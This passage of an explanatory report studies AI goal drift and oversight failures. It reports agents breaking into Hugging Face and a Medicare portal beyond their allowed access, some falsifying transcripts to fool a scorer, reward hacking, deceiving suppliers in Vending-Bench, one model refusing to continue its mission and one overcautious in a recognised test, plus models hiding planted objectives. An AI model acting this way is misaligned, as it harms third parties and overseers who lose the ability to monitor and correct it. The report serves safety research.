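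The instructions encouraged drama. They gave each agent a personality, a list of close bonds and tensions, and a "soul" in which to record its deepest convictions. They also encouraged agents to show strong feelings through physical actions and to prefer action to talk. Mira's role was to run social experiments on the other agents and publish the results. Emergence AI treats Mira's later experiments on the human operators as a surprise, but they were only a small step beyond that role. A tragic, public exit explained in the diary also fits the character.

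The instructions also told every agent that its ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive, so Mira did abandon an assigned goal. That does not mean it had acquired a final goal of ending itself. An agent with that goal could have died much more easily by not recharging, because its energy fell constantly. In the GPT-5-mini town, all ten agents died within seven days because they failed to do what survival required. The Mira in the Gemini-only town had the same model and role, and it survived the full 15 days.

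The best explanation is therefore that Mira was playing a role shaped by the instructions and by events in the mixed town, although the evidence comes from very few runs. Emergence AI could test this by restoring the town to the day before the vote and running it again with a plainer description of Mira's character. If Mira still sought removal under many such descriptions, and tried another method when the vote failed, the case that removal was a goal would be much stronger.

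### Repetition without distress

Models can also settle into a repetitive state unrelated to failure. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's testing, describes conversations in which two copies of the model talked freely. These usually turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in emoji, short blessings or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

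An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. A system can have an attractor without having a goal, although this behaviour resembles one of the signs of a goal. A marble, for example, rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. Each copy of Claude was replying to a partner with the same habits, so any warmth in one message came back slightly stronger in the next, and there was no user or task to interrupt the escalation. The spiritual language may well come from training text, where long and increasingly warm conversations about consciousness often become spiritual.

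This state resembles a degenerate goal in its results, since two agents exchanging blessings do nothing useful. To show that the models were pursuing it, researchers would need to see them working to reach it or resisting interruption. For example, researchers could give one copy an urgent task halfway through. If it dropped the blessings and did the task, it had only been following the conversation. If it pretended to work and returned to its partner whenever it could, the state would look much more like a goal.

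## Whether the goals of present agents hold over long tasks

The failures of Gemini and Mira are isolated cases, so they can't show how often agents lose their assigned goals. Several research teams have measured this by giving an agent a goal and following the agent through a long task. They use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the assigned goal.

If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that capable agents protect their goals, newer models should drift less than older ones. If instead goals shift with learning and circumstances, or smarter systems are less coherent, newer models should still drift or collapse, at least on the longest tasks. But these theories are about final goals, while the experiments give the agent a goal in its written instructions. A model may follow those instructions without valuing the goal.

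A task can also be long in different ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent with a small context window can complete a task of many steps if software keeps shortening its history, but it may lose information it needs.

### A trading job with a competing goal

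In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, assigned one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks served that goal and others served a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

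The researchers sent the agent emails from dissatisfied clients, news about more successful rivals and distracting technical questions, but never told it to change its goal. Once it started to drift, they also sent it articles praising its new direction. The most effective messages appealed to values from the model's training, for example with the claim that higher profits would help pension funds.

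They scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with scores above 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. With low emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the researchers told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other.

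Some of this drift may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human manager who kept getting emails about pollution might also conclude that the firm's priorities had changed. The firmer wording made the most difference to the two more capable models, which fits this explanation.

A harder version tested whether an instrumental goal could replace the main one. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of low emissions and sell its polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and it almost always sold the polluting stocks too. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bought low-emission stocks, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its polluting stocks it kept. An agent that had adopted profit as its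 goal should have kept buying profitable stocks, so Haiku's behaviour looks more like inertia than a change of goal.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length. The agents then drifted much less, so the amount of text since the original instruction was not the main cause. The researchers next restored the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish. The more gibberish the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, apparently because they copied the pattern. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

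### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each test used a very explicit prompt and was run ten times with different random settings. The newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. This supports the prediction that better models keep their assigned goals more reliably.

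The researchers then had each model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

In another test, the inherited record included 32 steps spent on the competing goal. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. The other models tended to invest new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. A company could run into this problem if it let a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard for supervising software to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

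The models may differ because some give more weight to the system prompt than to later user messages, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving models the goal of profit in the system prompt and then having a user ask for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3 followed it next most often, although it had drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude usually obeyed the user, although they had often resisted drift better than Qwen3. How closely a model followed the system prompt therefore did not reliably predict whether it would drift.

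The test most relevant to the theory of goal protection began with 15 steps of pursuing profit. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to assign low emissions as the goal instead. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. GPT-5.1 held its goal under pressure but dropped it as soon as the system prompt changed, which looks more like careful obedience than goal protection. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude may have been copying their earlier trades, since the version of Claude that reasons first usually switched.

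Inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o mini's record. But a model that drifted in this test might have been following values from its training, and many people would prefer that the sickest be treated first.

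### Running a vending machine

Agents can also fail without any pressure to pursue another goal. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and set prices. It could take up to 2,000 turns. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it could keep notes.

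Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But it sold nothing in one of those runs, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually started when an agent read an expected delivery date in an email and tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It could have solved the problem by waiting. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model instead concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When it continued to be charged the daily fee, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. It received automatic messages with instructions to continue its mission, but refused because "the business is dead".

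Agents rarely recovered from such loops. For about 1,300 messages in one run, o3-mini wrote about using its tools instead of calling them. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. After hundreds of messages, many of them despairing, it inferred from the date on an email that its goods had arrived, and made some sales.

Claude tried to close the business because it had misread the situation. This resembles self-termination, but Claude was not trying to end its own operation, and nothing suggests that stopping had been its goal from the start.

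Backlund and Petersson also checked whether models failed because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, but it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window would have filled on day 111. Even the higher correlation would not show that full windows cause failure, because a model that does more each day will both fill its window and stop selling in fewer simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better evidence against this explanation, because on average it kept selling for 51 days after its window had filled.

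### The newest results

Andon Labs, which made the test, has since replaced it with a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in early 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The margins of error for the five leading models are too small for any of them to have had a run end near zero, so the complete collapses of 2025 seem to have become much rarer among the best models.

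These scores measure business skill as well as persistence. Epoch AI's guide to the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Newer models don't always outscore older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 $10,537.

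All three models deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The models were still pursuing the profit they had been told to make, so an agent can keep its assigned goal and still behave badly.

Another problem with these tests is that models can recognise them. In the most recent result, from November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the original paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. The model suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were traps, placed only small orders and came twelfth. This looks like excessive caution rather than drift, and the model might behave differently in a real business.

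### When a summary deletes the rules

Long tasks can produce more text than a context window can hold, so software periodically replaces an agent's older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary is meant to let the agent continue the task, and it may leave out a rule that has not come up recently.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that must not email anyone outside the company. It refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but agrees to the same request after a summary has omitted the rule.

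Chen tested seven models on nine tasks of this kind. No model broke a rule while the full history was visible. After one round of compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 per cent of trials. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of trials.

To confirm that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 the same summary with and without the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of trials when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary included it. It also never broke the rule when given a long, unsummarised history, so length alone does not explain the failures.

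Violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, while violations of general safety rules, such as a ban on deleting a live database, rose by only 6 points. The second increase was smaller because training had already made the models reluctant to do such things.

Chen's solution was to store the rules separately and insert them word for word after every summary. This brought violations back to zero in the ordinary tests and added only about 47 tokens. The method works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly. The tests also used deliberately short summaries, so the 30 per cent figure may not apply to agents with longer ones.

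A summary could damage the goal in the same way. If it shortened "fix the bug without changing the tests" to "make the tests pass", the agent could meet its goal by editing the tests. The agent would then have a degenerate goal because the summary left out a condition, even though its values hadn't changed.

### Telling forgetting from a changed goal

Chen's experiments and the trading tests both showed drift, but of kinds that need different remedies. The agents in Chen's experiments had lost an instruction. In the trading tests, the goal was still in the system prompt, and some models could state it correctly but failed to act on it.

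Arjmandi's *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an experiment meant to separate two kinds of drift, in which an agent either loses its commitment to a plan or keeps the plan but applies it to the wrong object. When Arjmandi removed the component that stored and carried out the plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from zero to 100 per cent, while errors about objects stayed at zero. This result is unsurprising, because the agent was then scored against a plan it could not see. The main comparison used one game with three runs per condition, and no agent completed a level.

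None of these experiments shows that an agent's final goal changed. The models' parameters stayed fixed during the tasks, so a fresh copy with the original instructions and an empty history would start with the same tendencies as before. Any new goal would have to depend on the text the agent carried forward, including its notes.

A better experiment would start with a trading agent that had drifted from low emissions to buying profitable oil stocks. Researchers could save its state and make several copies, then change one thing for each:

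| Change | If it forgot the instruction | If it is copying its past trades | If profit has become its final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the goal of low emissions | It returns to that goal | It may keep buying oil | It keeps seeking profit, perhaps secretly |
| Make airlines more profitable than oil | It has no consistent reason to switch | It keeps buying oil | It buys airlines |
| Restate the goal, then let it write the notes for its successor | It records low emissions | It probably records low emissions, even if it still buys oil | It may leave out low emissions or record profit instead |

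Chen's test with the restored rule resembles the top row, and its result is consistent with forgetting. The results from models that inherited GPT-4o mini's record are more consistent with copying, especially for the models that bought the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones.

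## Why developers may not notice in time

Restating the goal to copies of a drifted agent helps only once someone suspects the drift. Developers often learn of a failure late, sometimes from someone else. None of the documented cases involved self-termination, but developers would have to rely on the same training logs, tests and alarms to catch it.

### A reversed sign overnight

Sometimes nobody is looking. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a bug from their work at OpenAI, where they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second network learned to predict their choices. The training reward combined this prediction with a penalty:

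training reward = predicted human preference − β × departure from the original model's writing

The penalty kept the text readable, and β set how much it counted.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought the lowest ratings it could get while still writing natural English. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only when training had finished.

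Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling an Andon cord. This would help only if the raters saw what the model was writing during training. In some of the team's experiments, people rated only what the model wrote before training.

This model wrote short passages of roughly fixed length, so it could not respond to bad rewards by stopping. An agent with an exit command could stop. If a bug made every reward negative, its best policy would be to quit immediately, as it would be for AIXI. The team would wake up to a model that did nothing, and might reasonably look for a fault in the software before checking the reward.

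Ziegler and colleagues also report that they often did not detect a drop in the quality of the ratings until a training run was complete, or well after. By the time their contractor identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Careless raters were hard to spot because an unusual choice was only weak evidence of carelessness. The researchers themselves agreed on the best of four options only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

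### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after running tests on it and having people examine it. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

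The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. It launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' vague concerns.

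OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was fast, but very many people were talking to the model, and the fault could show up in an ordinary conversation. Developers would have much less evidence if an agent failed only near the end of a week-long job.

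OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, this would have raised both the model's reward and its trial results, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

Ziegler and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained models to summarise text. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. These figures worried the researchers, who looked more closely and found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences because this was quick. They admit that they failed to detect and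 penalise the shortcut while collecting the ratings.

A degenerate goal would cause the same trouble in a more extreme form. If the customer-service agent sets its complaint counter to the maximum, a manager who tracks only that counter will think the month went very well. The failure shows up only in something the agent's reward does not depend on, such as whether customers are still writing in. A suspiciously high score can also be a warning, but only to someone who knows roughly what score is plausible.

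### Failures too rare for the test

A test can measure the right thing and still miss a failure because it is too short. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 runs and the developer tests 1,000 runs. The chance that all of them go well is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

so the test misses the fault about 90 per cent of the time. If customers then run the system a million times, the fault will appear about 100 times.

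Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean test shows. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the real failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of length n would have turned up at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

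| Runs without a failure | Highest rate left open (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

In Anthropic's tampering experiment, the model rewrote its scoring code in about 0.14 per cent of trials. At that rate, a test of 100 trials would find nothing 87 per cent of the time, and a test of 1,000 trials would find nothing about a quarter of the time. The comparison model showed no tampering in 100,000 trials, but its true rate could still be 3 in 100,000.

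The rule assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is particularly doubtful for long jobs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 one-hour tests without quitting. The rule still allows for a quitting rate as high as 0.3 per cent per hour. At that constant rate, the agent would quit during about 26 per cent of 100-hour jobs. The rate might not stay constant, because a longer job gives an agent more chances for the kind of misunderstanding that caused trouble in the vending-machine tests.

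The rule also assumes that one run has no effect on another. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If one agent can pass on a trick to hundreds of others, the trick's rarity among isolated agents is a poor guide to how many will end up using it.

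### Failures that outsiders found

OpenAI did not realise that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack until a week after it had ended. Its technical report lists earlier warnings it had received about the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, but the evaluations resumed two days later.

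The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it linked them to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the first warning.

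Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. So the alarms worked, at least in part, and people responded to them, but nobody had seen all the pieces and understood that they were connected. These dates come from OpenAI, because checking the company's own investigation was outside the scope of the work by Wijk and colleagues, who worked for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

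OpenAI later learned of another break-in, at a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, but nobody there read it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

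The Australian government's systems did not detect the breach either, and its investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In a third case, reported by Fortune (2026), moderators of a German wiki were already deleting pages made by OpenAI's agents in June, but the public did not learn of it until September. Researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

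| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who noticed it first | When OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | By 12 August, up to 55 days later |
| German wiki | June or earlier | The wiki's moderators, in June | Unclear |

Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem. *Whoops, we did it again*, a trade press article in Insurance Business, says that the company found comparable incidents only by manually auditing more than 140,000 evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed its own.

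These were not cases of degenerate goals. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending, as asked. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a by-product of its models trying to solve the evaluations. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That is attempted reward hacking, which is not by itself a sign of a degenerate goal, and the agents were not trying to stop.

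The delays are still informative because these agents were easy to notice. They scanned networks, overloaded a server and left tens of thousands of messages. An agent that quietly exits leaves its developers far less evidence to find.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review now goes back to November 2025. The same attack apparently prompted Anthropic's audit. Both companies already had the records, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. If agents have already ended their own runs deliberately, the evidence could also be in old logs that nobody has checked.

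Companies also learn less from each other's failures than they could. After the wiki story came out, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even a long and well-chosen test can give misleading results if the system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Leading models can often distinguish an evaluation from real work, though not reliably, and their reasoning sometimes includes statements that they may be in a test. Claude Fable 5.2's caution in the vending-machine test shows how detecting a test can affect behaviour.

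An agent that recognises tests can make a rare failure look even rarer during testing. Suppose an agent quits in 1 of every 1,000 jobs that it believes are real, and never in a job that it recognises as a test. If it recognised no tests, 1,000 test runs would have a 37 per cent chance of missing the failure. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the quitting rate during testing falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of missing the failure rises to about 90 per cent. A developer who saw no quits and applied the 3/n rule would get an upper bound on the quitting rate in tests, but that bound might not hold for real jobs.

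Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected their scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had exploited the intended weakness. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Because the agents expected one, they researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and worked out how to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications. These were all small, but developers rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did.

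Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The Hugging Face agents were in an evaluation, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. An agent might also be more willing to quit during a test because nothing depends on the result, in which case the test would exaggerate the problem. Running more tests of the same kind does not reveal whether the results overstate or understate the problem.

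More realistic tests would help, but they are risky when the failure is self-termination. The most realistic way to test whether an agent would shut down a service that people depend on is to let it run that service, so a failed test could cut those people off.

### Why a self-termination could pass for a crash

A deliberate self-termination may be especially easy to mistake for something else. This is an inference, and it would be hard to document because developers who mistook a self-termination for a crash would record it as a crash.

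Developers can easily see that an agent has stopped, because its work is left unfinished and somebody will probably complain. The cause is harder to identify, because programs also stop when they run out of memory, lose a network connection or hit a time limit. A log may show only that the process ended. Any reason the agent gave would be in the last few lines of its reasoning, which could be lost if the machine went down before saving them.

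Even with excellent records, investigators can be unable to tell why agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, but say they do not know why so many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. A large share of the runs in two batches stopped at the same time, although the batches had started at different times. This suggests an outside cause rather than a decision by the agents, but the investigators could not identify it.

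Restarting failed jobs makes developers even less likely to discover the cause. Software that manages large numbers of jobs commonly restarts any that fail, which is sensible when most failures are accidents. If an agent quits in 5 per cent of its runs and the software retries each failed job once, 99.75 per cent of jobs will finish, assuming the second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. A manager who looks only at the completion rate will see almost nothing wrong.

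Counting crashes would not help much either. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and 1 per cent of them crash for ordinary reasons. That is 100 crashes a day, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 10. If agents also quit deliberately in 1 of every 10,000 jobs, that adds one stop a day. After d days, the extra stops total d, while the typical chance variation in the total is about 10 × √d. The extra stops exceed twice that variation only after about 400 days, and this comparison works only if the company knows its normal crash rate exactly and the rate never changes. Reading a sample of the stopped runs would work better, if someone thought it worth the time.

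People also tend to look for a technical explanation first, as Google did when it attributed Gemini's self-reproach to a looping bug. They are usually right, but OpenAI's server failure in early July shows why it is worth checking. When responders investigated a service that had gone down under heavy use, they found an unauthorised administrator account.

Training may remove the evidence before anyone sees it. An attempt that ends early normally earns no reward for finishing, so the update makes whatever led to it less likely. This is good if it removes the tendency to quit, but it may remove only the quitting that happens in training and leave an agent that still quits in new situations. If the training software treats the early exit as a technical failure and discards the attempt, the update does not discourage quitting at all, and there may be no transcript to read.

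Developers make a similar selection between whole models. Given two versions of an agent, they will release the one that finishes its work and drop the one that keeps stopping, often without finding out why it stopped. Released products would then rarely show the problem, even if it were fairly common among the models they abandoned. Agents that end their own runs may therefore be a more common result of training than the few known cases suggest.

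## What a model's internals can reveal

When an agent stops and its log shows only that the process ended, saved records of the numbers inside the model at that moment may still show why it stopped. Researchers also hope to use such numbers to find a goal before it affects the model's behavior.

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and updates. Even fairly small models use lists of about 4,000 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers will mean, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

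### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose a developer wants to know when an agent is about to quit. The developer collects activations from 500 moments just before an agent quit and 500 moments when it carried on, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. If the model had only two activations, a and b, the formula might be

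score = 2a − b

with any score above 3 counting as a warning. A moment with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 5 and triggers a warning, while one with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 0. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers.

Probes take little compute to run, but this one needs 500 examples of quitting, and developers have few recordings of agents that chose to end themselves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, points out that a probe can also pick up information the model holds but doesn't use. If agents usually quit after long error messages, for instance, the probe might only have learned to recognise long error messages.

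A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of features, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that mixture. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a typical training formula:

loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active for any token. Suppose again that a model has two activations, and the autoencoder has three features: "exit" adds (1, 0), "error" adds (0, 1) and "giving up" adds (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from 3 units of "exit" and 4 of "error", with a total strength of 7, or from 5 units of "giving up" alone. Both are exact, but the single feature has a smaller penalty. People or another model name each feature afterwards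 by reading the passages in which it is strongest and guessing what they have in common.

Researchers often train the autoencoder once on a reference model and then freeze it, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does, so they can compare the same features before and after further training. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the persona patterns described earlier. They calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed after training on bad advice, and looked first at those that had risen most. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, only 7 to 27 per cent of features changed at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. That left a manageable 30 or so candidates per model to test.

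### Telling a goal from a topic or a mood

Finding a feature called "giving up" in a model is not enough to show that the model has giving up as a goal. The feature represents a topic if it is active whenever the model reads about people giving up. If it is active whenever the model's own work is going badly, it is closer to a mood, like the internal signs of distress that Soligo and colleagues measured in Gemma.

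Ngo and colleagues count an outcome as a model's goal if the model represents it and uses it to choose its actions. Suppose a warehouse agent's only goal has become a high number on its shipment counter. A researcher who has found this goal should see the agent represent that outcome even when nobody has mentioned the counter, and the representation should affect which plan the agent picks. Replacing it with a representation of crates leaving the building should make the agent start shipping crates again. If the replacement only makes the agent write less about counters, the researcher has found a representation of a topic rather than a goal.

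Most experiments test only part of this. The persona feature that Wang and colleagues found affected behaviour, but it represented a kind of character rather than an outcome. The features that rose in Vetter and colleagues' models concerned sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to bypass the model's restrictions. These describe how a model might behave but don't identify what it would be trying to achieve. A mesa-objective would be harder to recognise, because nobody knows what form it would take inside a large language model.

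### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model was hiding. Some researchers planted the objective, and others investigated the model without being told what the objective was.

The objective concerned reward models, which are learned models used in post-training to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained a language model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend bottled water or to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. This is close to a goal of getting high scores regardless of what the user needs.

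Part of the method was to train on documents describing a fictional world. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample story in its instructions for writing these documents. In the story, an Oxford team examines more than 500 reward models and finds that they share strange preferences. Later researchers find that the reward models also give very low scores to answers that admit a fault in training. If a model treated the story as true and pursued high scores, adding the chocolate and denying having done so would both serve that goal.

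The game compared auditors who could only talk to the model (black-box access) with auditors who could also examine its internals (white-box access). Three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

Four teams are too few to establish which methods work, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore given the auditing to AI agents, which can repeat it without memory of earlier attempts.

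### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent's attempts to find the same hidden objective. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

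The agent found the full objective in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, ten runs at the original 13 per cent rate would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

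The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. They had also developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate may overstate its ability. Two other agents examined only the models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though people still had to review the transcripts it flagged.

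### Fifty-six models with something to hide

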